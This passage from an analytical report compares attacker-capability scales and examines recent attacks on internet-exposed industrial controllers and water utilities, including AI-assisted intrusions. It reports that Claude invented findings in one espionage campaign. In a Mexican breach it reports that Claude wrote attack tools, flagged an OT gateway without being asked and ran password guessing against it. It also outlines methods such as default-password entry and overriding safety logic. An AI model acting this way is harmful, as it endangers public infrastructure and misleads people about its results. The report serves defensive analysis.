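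A score of 1 can also mislead. RAND treats it as "likely infeasible" when deciding which defences a developer needs, but the score covers any chance of success up to 20 per cent. At 20 per cent, ten independent attempts will produce at least one success 89 per cent of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰). At 2 per cent, which earns the same score, they will do so 18 per cent of the time. The difference matters far more to a country with thousands of small waterworks and an attacker who will settle for any of them than to a developer facing one amateur.

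The scores also assume that the victim is an average technology company with only basic security. For a vector aimed at a particular defence, such as an air gap, RAND assumed that the company had that defence. An attack succeeds if it makes real progress towards the weights, which may still be several steps away. The estimates include the attacker's willingness to go ahead, so they partly reflect intent as well as capability. They also account for any earlier attacks that a vector depends on, so multiplying the scores together, as with the three steps at the pumping station, could count the same difficulty twice.

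The experts mostly agreed about digital attacks. Their views varied much more on physical break-ins, supply chains and human intelligence, and more on OC4 and OC5 than on the lower levels. The estimated limits on what states can do are therefore the least certain. RAND suspects they may be too low, partly because many of its national security experts said most attacks by well-resourced states never become public.

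### The same levels for stolen ideas

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints the five definitions unchanged and applies them to the techniques and know-how behind AI models. A thief can memorize these insights, whereas stealing model weights requires copying terabytes of data. The paper defines five "insight security levels", each designed to stop operations at the OC level with the same number. It lists 44 attack vectors, six of them new, including former employees and people who read a screen over somebody's shoulder.

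Twenty experts took part in the study, which centred on a workshop in May 2025. They judged several vectors feasible even for amateurs, including compromise of the software supply chain, where an attacker tampers with code that other people build into their products. The most similar vector scored 1 for amateurs in 2024, but the two sets of scores aren't comparable, so the difference doesn't measure how far amateurs have come in a year. In the later study, the experts rated each vector on a binary scale, and the researchers converted the totals to a five-point scale. A high score there probably means that many experts thought an attack feasible, not that it would usually work.

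### Older scales from defence and industry

A decade before RAND's report, advisers to the Pentagon divided attackers by what they do about vulnerabilities, the flaws that let an intruder in. The Defense Science Board's *Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat* (2013) has six tiers:

- Tiers I and II use known vulnerabilities. Tier I attackers rely on other people's tools, while those in Tier II can write their own.
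- Tiers III and IV find new vulnerabilities. Tier IV consists of larger, well-organised teams, either state or criminal.
- Tiers V and VI create vulnerabilities, for instance by tampering with a product before the victim buys it. Tier VI states can combine this with spies, bribery and physical entry, and can run many such operations at once.

The top two tiers differ in "scale", which means the money, people and equipment an attacker has to keep many operations going, not the number of sites one operation affects.

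The Board's example of creating a vulnerability predates the internet. Between 1976 and 1984, sixteen IBM typewriters that Soviet agents had modified reached the US embassy in Moscow and the mission in Leningrad, where they transmitted nearly every keystroke to a listening post. The Americans learned of the bugging only through a tip from another intelligence service. Even with the tip, about 25 engineers spent months searching with X-ray equipment, six days a week.

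The Board thought that good defences could deal with Tiers I and II, and that Tiers III and IV also called for measures such as plans to limit the damage. It considered a full defence against Tiers V and VI impossible, so it also wanted deterrence, better intelligence on those attackers and a core of military forces isolated from the rest. Investigators may not be able to tell an attacker's tier from an incident, however. Capable attackers use the simplest method that works and keep their best tools hidden, and a state may lend its tools to a criminal group. The Pentagon's own test teams always got into its networks with Tier I and II methods, so a successful break-in is weak evidence of the intruder's skill.

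Industry took a different approach in IEC 62443, a series of standards for the security of industrial control systems. According to the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which develops the series with the ISA99 committee, it has four security levels that match defences to the strength of a possible attacker. Engineers divide a plant into zones and the "conduits" that connect them, then set a level for each zone and conduit on each of seven requirements. A zone might need level 3 for identifying its users but only level 1 for keeping data confidential. That would suit the pumping station, where a stranger could do little harm by learning the water level but a lot by falsifying it.

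*IEC 62443 Standard*, a summary by the industrial equipment maker Schneider Electric, matches attackers to these levels partly by whether they have skills specific to industrial control systems. RAND and the Defense Science Board do not record this distinction. Level 1 covers mistakes by people with no attack skills, and level 2 covers isolated individuals with generic skills. Level 3 covers a hacker group with industrial control skills, and level 4 covers multidisciplinary teams that also have those skills and run a whole campaign. The summary also rates motivation and uses labels such as "hacktivist" and "terrorist", so it mixes intent with capability.

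Users can easily confuse these levels with RAND's security levels, which also begin at SL1. RAND's SL1 should stop most amateurs, but ISCI's *62443 SL2 as a Minimum Baseline* (2024) recommends against settling for the industrial SL1 because that level doesn't address intentional attacks at all.

Security teams exchange information about attackers in a format called STIX. Its version 2.0 vocabulary for skill, *6.11 Threat Actor Sophistication*, has seven values: none, minimal, intermediate, advanced, expert, innovator and strategic. A "strategic" attacker can introduce vulnerabilities through supply chains, much like the Board's Tier V. STIX rates resources separately because even an unskilled attacker may have a crime ring behind him. RAND cites STIX for some of these distinctions but deliberately merges them into a cruder scale so that people can compare attackers quickly.

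An earlier version of STIX's vocabulary, *ThreatActorSophisticationVocab-1.0*, describes an innovator as someone who knows networks, operating systems, programming languages, firmware and the layout of infrastructure. Someone could know all of this without knowing how physical equipment behaves, for example when a pump runs dry.

| Scale | What it ranks | What sets the level | What it adds to the others |
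|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, OC1 to OC5 | Operations | Resources and skill combined | Figures for people and time |
| Defense Science Board, Tiers I to VI | Attackers | Whether they use, find or create vulnerabilities | A different response for each pair of tiers |
| IEC 62443, SL1 to SL4 | Defences of a zone or conduit | The attacker they should withstand | Industrial skill, and separate levels for seven requirements |
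| STIX sophistication | Attackers | Skill alone | A place for the skilled but poor attacker |

### From stealing weights to stopping a pump

RAND chose to study weights partly because a thief who has them needs little else to use the model. He needs the architecture, which he may be able to infer from the weights, and computing power, which RAND estimated would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. Stolen ideas are harder to exploit. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that a training recipe is of little use to a thief without the computing power, data and engineers to carry it out, though he might sell it to someone who has them.

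Sabotage demands still more, because the attacker has to understand the target before acting. A thief can copy a file and work out what to do with it later, but an intruder at the pumping station who doesn't understand the process may only alert the operators. This is control in the target sense, which RAND's levels don't measure. For OC4 and OC5, RAND names professionals in cybersecurity, human intelligence gathering and physical operations, followed by "etc.", so a team of 100 could satisfy the definition without a water engineer. It could presumably hire one within the year, but a lone attacker at OC1 would have to know the process already or learn it in a few days.

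The levels may also underestimate how easily an attacker could do some kinds of damage. RAND expects the size of frontier models to make theft easier to detect or prevent, but a command to stop a pump is too small to give defenders that advantage. RAND's security levels also focus on keeping the weights secret. Waterworks operators care more about whether their readings are correct and their pumps keep running, which the report leaves out of scope.

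RAND's vectors for getting in are the part of its work most likely to transfer to infrastructure. Its score suggests that an OC4 operation has a 20 to 40 per cent chance of gaining digital access to an air-gapped pumping station. Multiplying that by the practised team's invented chances of 0.8 for knowledge and 0.6 for control would give the whole attack about a 10 to 19 per cent chance of success. Only the access estimate comes from experts, and they were thinking of technology companies. An OC level used for infrastructure therefore needs a separate rating for process knowledge, as Zhang's grid does.

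### Headcount when AI agents do the work

Ten professionals working for several months used to be a reasonable sign of an OC3 operation, but an espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025 makes that sign harder to interpret. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group it called GTG-1002, and said the group had used Claude Code against about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A small number of the intrusions succeeded. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign.

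Security researchers disputed parts of this account. Kevin Beaumont criticised Anthropic for publishing no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that would let other defenders look for the same intruders and check the story. Dan Tentler of the security firm Phobos Group told *Ars Technica* that he didn't believe attackers could get so much more out of the models than everyone else does. Anthropic reported that Claude had overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by claiming to have obtained passwords that didn't work. The attackers relied mostly on ready-made open-source tools.

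The 80 to 90 per cent figure is hard to interpret even if it is accurate. If a machine tries a thousand passwords and a person chooses the victim, the machine has taken nearly all the actions but made few of the important decisions, so the figure can't tell us how many fewer hackers a campaign needs. It does make it plausible that a few people could now run a campaign that once needed a larger team, at least for espionage, where gaining access is most of the task. This may not extend to sabotage, since Anthropic described no attempt to interfere with a chemical plant.

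RAND defines an OC3 operation as "comparable to" ten professionals working for months, so two people whose AI agents do the work of ten could still count as OC3. But an investigator can no longer infer the level by counting people or days. Budgets have also become less informative. The coding agent that solved the challenges from RAND's hacking trial cost less than $20, so an OC1 attacker could pay for fifty such runs, though nobody was defending the computers in those challenges.

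Agents reduce the labour an attack takes, but some of what defines the upper levels is no easier to get. An agent can't give a criminal group legal cover or the power to intercept a country's communications, and placing a spy as an employee still takes as long as the hiring process. Somebody also has to notice when the agent has made up a result. GTG-1002 did not control its main tool, in Zhang's sense of control over assets, because Anthropic could ban its accounts and did so once it had identified them.

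The comparison with ten professionals is also hard to apply because the professionals can use agents too. A small group with today's agents may have risen a level if the benchmark is ten people with 2024 tools, but may not have if those ten people also have today's agents. RAND's definitions, reprinted unchanged in 2026, don't specify the tools, so an analyst who assigns an OC level now has to state which year's tools the comparison assumes.

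## Attacks on internet-exposed industrial controllers, 2023 to 2026

RAND's experts thought that even a team of 100 people would usually fail to get into an air-gapped network. Thousands of industrial controllers have no such gap because they are connected to the internet. For the attacks on them between 2023 and 2026, this section uses access, control and scale in the target senses that this report adds to Zhang's taxonomy. Access means reaching the controller, control means making the industrial process do what the intruder intends, and scale means the number of sites one operation affects.

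The company Censys scans the internet for connected devices. In April 2026, its *Iranian-Affiliated APT Targeting of Rockwell/Allen-Bradley PLCs* (2026) reported 5,219 exposed Rockwell Automation devices worldwide, including 3,891 in the United States, with a disproportionate share on mobile phone networks. On 30 July, its *CISA Alert* (2026) reported 4,148 exposed Rockwell devices, along with 4,117 Siemens controllers from one product line and 2,072 Schneider Electric devices of all kinds. If the two Rockwell counts have the same scope, the number of exposed devices fell by about a fifth in under four months. Censys warns that an exposed device isn't necessarily a victim.

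### The CyberAv3ngers campaign of 2023

In November 2023, a group calling itself CyberAv3ngers put anti-Israel messages on controllers at the Municipal Water Authority of Aliquippa, Pennsylvania. Staff switched to manual operation, and the incident led to the CISA alert about Unitronics controllers. Contractor's *Wave of Cyberattacks Targets Nation's Water Infrastructure* reports that the intruders disabled a device regulating water pressure at a booster station, but the drinking water stayed safe.

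The group looked like hacktivists, but US agencies tie it to the cyber command of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. At first, it spent about two years claiming attacks on Israeli infrastructure that it had made up, according to the security company Tenable, cited in a *Register* article that SoylentNews (2026) reposted.

*Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), by seven US agencies including the FBI and CISA, reports at least 75 compromised devices. The agencies describe the targets as US-based, but Tenable places the 75 devices in the United States, Israel, Britain and Ireland, so the US total may be smaller. Tenable says the group got in through default passwords.

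The intruders also replaced the controllers' programs with their own code, which the agencies were still finding in 2026. An attacker can stop a controller from doing its job this way without understanding the pump it controls. At Aliquippa, staff could run the pumps by hand.

### The Iran-linked campaign from March 2026

War between Iran and the United States began in February 2026. By March, a group that the seven agencies call Iranian-affiliated was disrupting controllers in American water systems, energy companies and government facilities. The first version of the agencies' advisory, published on 7 April, focused on Rockwell controllers. An update on 22 July added controllers made by Schneider Electric, Siemens and possibly other companies.

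The attackers used rented servers and the manufacturers' programming software. They copied the controllers' program files, changed or deleted parts of them, and falsified the figures on operators' screens. The agencies give no number of victims, but report operational disruption and financial loss in "a few cases".

One American victim fared worse than the waterworks attacked in 2023. The attackers loaded a program that preserved the logic for downstream functions but overrode the instructions that kept the process within safe limits. The agencies also found changes that disabled alarms and shutdown logic, so a process could become unsafe without warning. Making these changes required telling the safety instructions apart from the rest, which takes some process knowledge or at least skill in reading controller programs.

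The agencies report no injuries or wrecked equipment. Overriding a safety limit does harm only if the process then exceeds that limit, so the attackers would still have needed to push the process past it or wait for a fault. The agencies don't say whether the attackers tried, or whether staff noticed in time.

### US water systems in summer 2026

On 26 and 27 July, a coordinated attack hit more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota. The town of Braham asked residents to stop watering their lawns because its reserves were limited, but solved the problem the same day. Maple Plain declared a state of emergency to coordinate resources more freely. State officials reported disruption at some utilities but no effect on drinking water safety, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Urges Water Utilities to Disconnect Exposed Systems*.

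The attacks extended beyond Minnesota. On 30 July the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) counted incidents in at least seven states, while CBS News' *At least 12 states report cyberattacks on water systems* cites unnamed sources who put the figure at a dozen or more. TechRadar's *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted in July 2026* (2026) reports that CISA observed attackers targeting more than 100 exposed water systems that month. The United States has 152,000 public water systems, according to CBS News' *America's water systems are getting hacked amid security gaps*, so the attackers targeted roughly one in 1,500.

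In most incidents with public details, the attackers locked operators out of their controllers or cut the controllers off from the network, so the utilities could no longer monitor or adjust their equipment remotely. At a pumping station in Clayton County, Georgia, the disruption caused a severe drop in pressure, which can let untreated groundwater into the pipes, and the county told residents to boil their water. Báo Mới's *Tin tặc nhắm vào hơn 100 cơ sở cấp nước Mỹ*, a Vietnamese report, relays this case along with FBI findings of pressure loss and local flooding at several facilities.

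Staff limited the damage by running the equipment by hand, as at Aliquippa, but CISA called some of this manual operation "sustained". A small utility may have one IT person responsible for everything from email to the treatment plant, as John Watters of the security company iCounter says in SC Media's *Unspecified actors making AI-assisted attacks on critical infrastructure*. Manual operation works for a few days if someone who knows how to do it can get to the site. It would be a weaker defence against attackers who kept locking out the same utilities for months.

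Many reports blamed Iran for the July attacks, on varying evidence. Tenable suspected CyberAv3ngers because the methods and timing fitted, and *Mapping Iranian Cyberattacks on U.S. Water Systems* (Musheno, 2026) also treats the attacks as Iranian. SC Media's *Unspecified threat actors targeting US water systems, CISA warns* points out that the notices from Minnesota, CISA and the FBI did not mention Iran. The seven agencies did blame Iranian-affiliated actors in their April advisory, updated days earlier, but only for the campaign that began in March.

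### The British power plant

Around the time the American water attacks began, Iran-backed hackers broke into a British power plant and prompted a four-day shutdown, the *Telegraph* reported. Axios' *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* relays the report and adds that the type of plant and the devices involved remain unknown.

The shutdown had no effect on Britain's wider power supply, presumably because other plants covered the loss. It is unclear who stopped the plant. If the hackers shut it down deliberately, they had achieved control in the target sense. If the operators shut it down as a precaution while they checked their equipment, access alone was enough to cause the four-day shutdown. Markus Mueller of the industrial security company Nozomi Networks told Axios he had medium confidence that the same actor was behind the British and American attacks.

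### Why reaching many controllers did not bring control

When a controller accepts connections from anyone on the internet, a weak attacker can skip the hardest step, gaining access, so an attacker's tier makes little difference to whether they get in. Third parties often create this exposure. CISA warned that the exposed connections include mobile modems that operators, vendors or contractors installed, and that some utilities have no record of them.

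What he can do afterwards varies much more. The incidents fall into a rough order by how much process knowledge they required.

| What the intruder did | Where | Process knowledge required | Reported physical result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read from and wrote to controller memory, probably to test methods | US sites with Siemens controllers, August 2026 | Little | None |
| Defaced a controller or replaced its whole program | At least 75 devices, 2023 | Little | A pressure device out of service at Aliquippa |
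| Locked operators out | US water systems, July 2026 | Little | Pressure loss, local flooding |
| Overrode safety instructions and left other logic working | One US victim, reported July 2026 | Considerable | Safe limits overridden, with no public report of injury or damage |

The water incidents of July had physical effects, but the attackers may not have chosen them. When an intruder locks operators out of a pumping station, the effect depends on how full the tank is, what the pump was doing at the time and how soon someone reaches the site. The same action might empty a tank in one town, flood a station in another and go unnoticed in a third. The attackers in Clayton County may have intended to lower the water pressure, or they may have happened to hit a station with little water in reserve.

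The invented figures for the pumping station illustrate the ceiling. The beginner had a 0.1 chance of knowing what change would do damage and a 0.05 chance of making the pumps do it. With certain access, his chance at each station is 0.1 × 1 × 0.05, or 0.5 per cent. For *n* exposed stations, the expected number of successes is:

expected successes = *n* × 0.005

A beginner with a 0.5 per cent chance of success at each station would average five successes across 1,000 stations. If the attempts were independent, he would have a 99 per cent chance of at least one. The practised team's chance at each station is 0.8 × 1 × 0.6, or 48 per cent, so it would expect a success after about two stations. Attacking many stations can therefore make up for poor control, but only for an attacker who doesn't mind where he succeeds. A beginner who wants to cut off one particular town still has only a 0.5 per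 cent chance of doing so.

Treating the outcomes at different stations as independent is a generous assumption, because an attacker who misunderstands pumps will misunderstand them at every station. An average of five successes may mean that most beginners have none and a few have many. The calculation also counts only effects that the attacker chose. Lockouts require neither of the two difficult steps, so a weak attacker can cause many of them without controlling the physical result.

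### What the August advisory claims for AI

On 19 August, the National Security Agency (NSA), CISA, the FBI, the Department of Energy and the EPA published *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026, AA26-231A). They warned that attackers were preparing to compromise Siemens controllers in the United States with AI-generated scripts disguised as ordinary monitoring tools. The scripts used public information, known weaknesses and open-source software for communicating with industrial equipment. The most frequent targets were in manufacturing, energy, water, chemicals, food and agriculture, and commercial facilities.

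The agencies call the use of AI "an evolution in threat actor capabilities" that is "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time" needed to write working attack scripts. They also say AI lets attackers adopt new methods quickly and adapt to defences.

The agencies give no figures for any of this. Measuring marginal uplift requires specifying an attacker, a baseline and an outcome, and the advisory specifies none of them. "Dramatically" could mean that a beginner can now write a script he could never have written before, or that a professional finishes in an hour instead of a day. The baseline matters because the open-source software already handles much of the communication with a controller, and a competent programmer could use it without AI. The agencies also don't explain how they recognised the scripts as AI-generated.

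They do not give a number of victims or report any confirmed damage. They list consequences that unauthorised access "could" cause, from spoiled products to safety accidents. They judge that the attackers were probably carrying out reconnaissance, testing their methods and preparing for later disruption. George Mason University's Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI likewise describes the activity as mainly reconnaissance, development and testing "rather than confirmed destructive attacks".

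The advisory also doesn't connect the scripts to the July lockouts. Axios wrote that the device in the August warning had played a key role in the water attacks, but according to the FBI account in Báo Mới, those attacks centred on two older lines of Rockwell controllers. CISA listed Siemens among the makers affected in July, so some overlap is possible. Even so, there is no public evidence that AI wrote the tools used in the lockouts, and the lockouts did not require sophisticated tools.

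The agencies don't name the August attackers either. Tom's Hardware's *US authorities say Siemens controllers used for water and other infrastructure* opens by attributing a claim about "Iranian hackers" to the agencies, but later says they gave no origin for the attackers. *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks* (Greig, 2026) correctly calls the attackers unidentified. An Iranian link is plausible because Iranian-affiliated actors had targeted Siemens controllers earlier in the summer, but a criminal group could download the same public software.

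### "Evolution" and saved time

Security experts told Axios that AI reduces the time and expertise hackers need to understand specialised equipment and exploit existing weaknesses, but has not fundamentally changed how they break in. Mueller said that attackers once might have had to buy a controller or study its manuals before attacking one.

The two accounts differ less than the word "evolution" suggests. Like the experts, the agencies say AI reduces the expertise and time attackers need, and the methods they list (searching for exposed devices, using weak passwords, exploiting known flaws) all predate AI. The main difference is that the agencies also claim AI helps attackers adapt to defences, but they give no example of an attacker getting past a defence this way.

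Saving attackers time can still greatly increase expected harm, which also grows with the number of attempts. If AI halves the work of preparing for a new make of controller, the same group could prepare for twice as many makes in the same time. Scale, in the sense of the number of targets, would then grow even if no single attack became more effective.

AI might also make up for some missing assets. If a model can explain a controller well enough to replace part of a rehearsal, an attacker with no real controllers to practice on is less limited. However, testing the model's advice on a live waterworks could alert the staff.

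Brian Proctor, who runs Frenos, a company that tests the security of industrial systems, is more worried. He told Greig that the barrier for attackers used to be expertise but is now time, and that the time they need is getting shorter. He called the August activity the first half of an operation meant to cause physical effects, and said the second half "is cheap once the first half is done".

If Proctor is right, the step from access to control provides little protection. Attackers overrode safety instructions at one American victim, which supports his view by showing that they sometimes take that step. But the agencies describe only one such victim in detail, and in July, when attackers targeted more than 100 water systems, most of the known incidents were lockouts. If altering a process were as easy as locking operators out, known cases of it should be more common, unless the attackers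 are holding back or the utilities haven't noticed.

Benny Czarny, the founder of the security company OPSWAT, agreed in Infosecurity Magazine that AI makes attack scripts much easier to write, but thought the main lesson was to stop giving attackers access to the controllers. Scripts sent over the internet can't reach a controller that is inaccessible from it, whether a person or an AI wrote them. Czarny and Proctor both sell security services, as do most of the experts in this debate, though disconnecting a controller is among the cheaper measures they could recommend.

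### Findings up to December 2026

On 30 November, Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, published the most detailed public account of the group. *The Evolution of CyberAv3ngers Water and Wastewater Systems Targeting* (2026), written with Siemens' product security team, links CyberAv3ngers to a sustained campaign against water and energy organisations in the United States and Britain. The seven agencies had described the group's 2023 campaign as similar to the one that began in March 2026, but had not said outright that the same group was responsible. Unit 42 attributes both campaigns to CyberAv3ngers and describes the group's move from defacing screens to manipulating safety controls.

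Unit 42 found that the group had prepared for much longer than the government's warnings suggested. Between January 2025 and July 2026, it rented more than 65 servers from six European hosting companies, according to ThreatRoundup's *CyberAv3ngers Built an 18-Month Toolkit to Rewire US Water PLCs* (2026). The group had held one address since January 2024. The servers had ordinary commercial engineering software on them, and each month from March to June 2026 the group added tools for another family of industrial equipment to one of them. On one day in November 2025, nine of the group's addresses sent 4,423 probes to 16 organisations.

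Unlike the states that have built purpose-made sabotage tools, the group needed no custom malware, according to IntelFusions' *CyberAv3ngers pre-positioned servers to hit water PLCs* (2026). Siemens found no previously unknown flaws in its industrial products. Unit 42 used its own network data to confirm scanning and queries to industrial devices, but relied on CISA's reporting for the rewritten safety logic. Its evidence is therefore stronger for preparation than for physical effects. ThreatRoundup notes that Unit 42 does not claim that any water became unsafe.

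The group ranks at the top of Zhang's grid for time horizon, because it pursued the campaign for far longer than six months. Its rented servers and commercial software are only General assets, the lowest tier, although a military organisation like the Revolutionary Guard Corps presumably owns much more.

The campaign's duration suggests OC4 on RAND's scale, but its methods suggest a lower level. The Defense Science Board has warned that capable attackers use the simplest method that works. This group had no reason to use anything more advanced against open controllers, so the campaign shows only the group's minimum capability.

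The security company Securin found hundreds of water controllers still open to the internet after the summer, according to *42% of security flaws found across US water equipment have no fix* (Udinmwen, 2026). Contractors may have connected most of them without the utilities realising. If 42 per cent of known flaws have no fix, updates can't fully protect these controllers, but disconnecting them from the internet protects against both known and unknown flaws.

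Officials have become firmer about attribution, but only in general terms. In written testimony to Congress, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin said Iranian government hackers and pro-Iran criminals had targeted US networks since the war began, with a growing focus on water, energy and other sectors. Hindustan Times' *Iran-linked cyberattacks have targeted US energy, water and financial systems* reports no attribution of the individual July incidents.

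Suspected Iranian attacks have also reached simpler machines. NDTV's *Iran Dials Up Cyber Attack Pressure, Targets Supermarkets, Water Systems*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that attackers remotely raised the temperature of hundreds of grocery store refrigerators in Europe, some to 49 degrees Celsius, and spoiled food. It adds that France blames the Revolutionary Guards for attacks on supermarket refrigerators. The attackers almost certainly meant to spoil the food, and they needed to know only one thing about the process, that food has to stay cold. An attacker who knew as little about a waterworks would probably achieve less there.

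## An AI-assisted intruder at a Mexican water utility

An attacker who broke into the water and drainage utility for the Monterrey area of Mexico used two commercial AI models. One of them pointed him from the utility's office network towards its operational technology (OT), which he failed to enter. Investigators obtained the attacker's own files, so the evidence of AI use is much better than for the Siemens controller scripts that US agencies warned about later, in August 2026. The agencies said those scripts were AI-generated but didn't explain how they knew.

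In this section, "access" and "control" refer to the target, as in this report's extension of Zhang's taxonomy. Only the rating of the attacker's own assets uses Zhang's original senses.

### The attacker's files

The utility was one of several Mexican public bodies that the attacker broke into between December 2025 and February 2026. Gambit Security, an Israeli start-up, discovered the campaign by recovering materials from servers the attacker controlled, according to Check Point's *AI attacks are no longer experimental*. Gambit then asked Dragos, an industrial security company, to examine the intrusion at the utility. Dragos' *AI in the Breach*, published in May 2026, draws on more than 350 artifacts, most of them malicious scripts that AI had written.

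Such files are strong evidence of what the attacker asked for and ran but weaker evidence of what happened to the victims. Mexico's tax authority and electoral institute dismissed the reported breaches, according to SC Media. The investigators' totals also differ. Gambit counted nine organisations, including the utility, while the download page for Dragos' *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications* mentions 11 government organisations and the utility.

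SOCRadar's *Claude Code & ChatGPT Used to Steal Millions of Records* (2026), a security company's summary of Gambit's technical report, says the attacker took 195 million taxpayer records from the tax authority, and about 3,500 procurement records and 5,000 supplier bids from the utility. He also tried to spread through the utility's network, but good maintenance and careful handling of passwords hindered him. Dragos nevertheless calls the compromise of the office network "significant".

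Both AI companies confirmed that the attacker had used their models. An Anthropic representative said in Engadget's *Hacker used Anthropic's Claude chatbot to attack multiple government agencies in Mexico* that the company had investigated, disrupted the activity and banned the accounts involved. OpenAI also banned accounts. It said in Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI and Anthropic LLMs Used in Critical Infrastructure Cyber-Attack, Warns Dragos* that the attacker had carried out the campaign with other companies' models and used GPT-4.1 "in parallel" to analyse and summarise what he collected. OpenAI added that such analysis can also serve legitimate security work. These replies support the investigators' account of how AI was used, but don't confirm their figures for the stolen data.

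### What Claude and GPT-4.1 did

Claude did most of the hands-on work, including planning the intrusion, writing and repairing tools, and running commands on the victims' machines. GPT-4.1 processed the data that came back and wrote structured reports in Spanish. Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* reports that GPT-4.1 produced 2,597 reports on 305 internal servers at the tax authority, and that the attacker fed them back to Claude. Because this analysis helped guide the next steps, OpenAI's distinction between analysis and attack is less clear than its statement suggests.

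Over the whole campaign, the attacker gave Claude 1,088 prompts, which led to 5,317 commands in 34 sessions. The average of about five commands per prompt shows that the attacker was giving instructions throughout. Gambit attributes about 75 per cent of the remote commands to Claude. Like Anthropic's figure for the GTG-1002 espionage campaign, this percentage counts actions, not the decisions behind them.

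Dragos focuses mainly on a 17,000-line Python script that Claude wrote and named "BACKUPOSINT v9.0 APEX PREDATOR". The attacker used it as his main tool once he was inside a network. Its 49 modules handle tasks such as mapping the network, collecting passwords and reading databases. Gambit describes a 17,550-line tool that passed data from the servers to GPT-4.1. ThreatCluster's summary of Gambit's work, *AI-Driven Cyberattack Compromises Nine Mexican Government Agencies*, calls that tool BACKUPOSINT.py, so Dragos and Gambit are probably describing the same script.

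Dragos says Claude reduced days or weeks of tool development to hours. Claude revised the script whenever something failed. Within two days, it also turned a separate, basic program for controlling compromised machines into a professional one. Gambit's log from another part of the campaign shows eight edits to one script in seven minutes.

The script's length is a poor measure of its power. It averages about 350 lines per module, and the modules all rely on techniques that were already public. A practised intruder without AI would have been unlikely to write 17,000 lines himself, because he could have downloaded existing tools for most of these tasks. Claude's marginal uplift is therefore the time it saved in adapting those tools to each network. Dragos instead compares Claude with traditional tool development, which probably makes the saving look larger. Claude also refused some requests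 during the campaign, and a fair estimate would subtract the time the attacker lost as a result. Even so, adapting tools to nine organisations in about two months is a lot of work for one person, and Claude did much of it.

### The industrial gateway

The attacker entered the utility's office network in January 2026 and had Claude survey it. Claude found a server running an industrial gateway, which passes data between the operational technology (OT) and the office network and lets staff monitor and control equipment through a web page. The attacker hadn't asked it to look for OT, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude AI Guided Hackers Toward OT Assets During Water Utility Intrusion*. Claude rated the gateway a high-value target because of its link to critical infrastructure and recommended prioritizing it.

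Claude then ran two rounds of automated password guessing against the gateway, and both failed. The attacker went back to stealing data elsewhere. Dragos found no evidence that he reached a control system or saw anything of the utility's industrial operations.

The accounts differ on who decided to attack the gateway. Dragos describes Claude as analysing the gateway, preparing the attempt and carrying it out, and does not mention an order from the attacker. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* says Claude acted on an instruction. The second account seems more likely, given how often the attacker sent prompts. If it is right, Claude suggested the attack and the attacker accepted the suggestion.

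Dragos found that the attacker never entered the OT environment, and it says investigators have not yet seen autonomous AI compromise or disrupt infrastructure in real attacks. It still advertises its report as an account of the "first documented AI-assisted attack on an OT environment", in which an AI "autonomously" targeted industrial control systems.

### The attacker on Zhang's six attributes

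Investigators have not identified the attacker or tied him to a known group, though he consistently used Spanish. The table applies Zhang's tiers to what the investigators reported and has a separate row for process knowledge.

| Attribute | Rating | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication (skill with AI) | S3, Advanced | Inferred | He linked two models through custom tools, but Claude wrote much of the code |
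| Prior domain knowledge: cyberattack | P2 to P4, Aware to Skilled | Inferred | He prepared carefully, but asked Claude to explain unfamiliar systems |
| Process knowledge | None given | Unknown | He never reached a point where he needed it |
| Organizational capacity | C1, Siloed | Inferred | Gambit's evidence points to one operator |
| Operational infrastructure | I1, General | Inferred | He used ordinary servers and commercial AI accounts, and may own more |
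| Financial capacity | None given | Unknown | No investigator published a budget |
| Time horizon | T4, Sustained | Known | He was preparing in November 2025 and stealing data until mid-February 2026 |

Only the time horizon is well established. Live Science refers to a "small group" of attackers, but that would not necessarily change the organisation rating, because C1 covers up to four people. It is hard to estimate how much money the attacker had. The visible costs, a few servers and some AI use, might fit within Zhang's lowest two tiers, but a rich attacker could have run the same cheap campaign.

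The taxonomy has a weakness in how it rates AI skill. This attacker had the automated workflows that mark S3, but he may have got them just by prompting a model, as anyone at S1 can. Having such workflows is no longer strong evidence of skill if a model can build them on request.

His knowledge of cyberattacks matters more for measuring uplift, and commentators disagree about it. Portnox, which sells network security, says AI "made a skilled attacker faster" but did not let him do anything previously impossible. SOCRadar says AI also filled gaps in his technical knowledge. The Japanese outlet ITmedia says Dragos' report found that he lacked advanced skills. The published evidence does not settle whether he was a skilled attacker who mainly saved time or a weak one who may have done things he could never have managed alone.

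### Recognition, entry and process knowledge

AI clearly helped the attacker write tools and probably helped the attacker recognise the gateway. Dragos says Claude identified the OT link within hours of the attacker entering the office network, and that the same work usually takes a person considerably longer, but it gives no figure.

A person who noticed the gateway could have looked up its name on the web and learned much the same thing. The difficulty was noticing it, because someone searching several organisations for records to steal could easily overlook one unfamiliar server. A model that reads every result can flag it with little extra work. On this reading, AI helped more by spotting the gateway than by providing rare knowledge, and that help would still be useful to an attacker with limited time.

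AI did not make the OT meaningfully easier to enter in this case. Help Net Security credits the utility's decent password practice. That was a modest barrier, and the attacker gave up after two rounds. An attacker intent on stopping the pumps would probably have kept trying or looked for another way in, so the case doesn't show how well the gateway would have withstood a determined attacker.

The attack failed before the attacker needed process knowledge. If the password guessing had worked, he would have had access to the gateway and perhaps some ability to give commands. He would then have needed to know what those commands would do to the water supply. The incident does not show how well Claude would have explained that.

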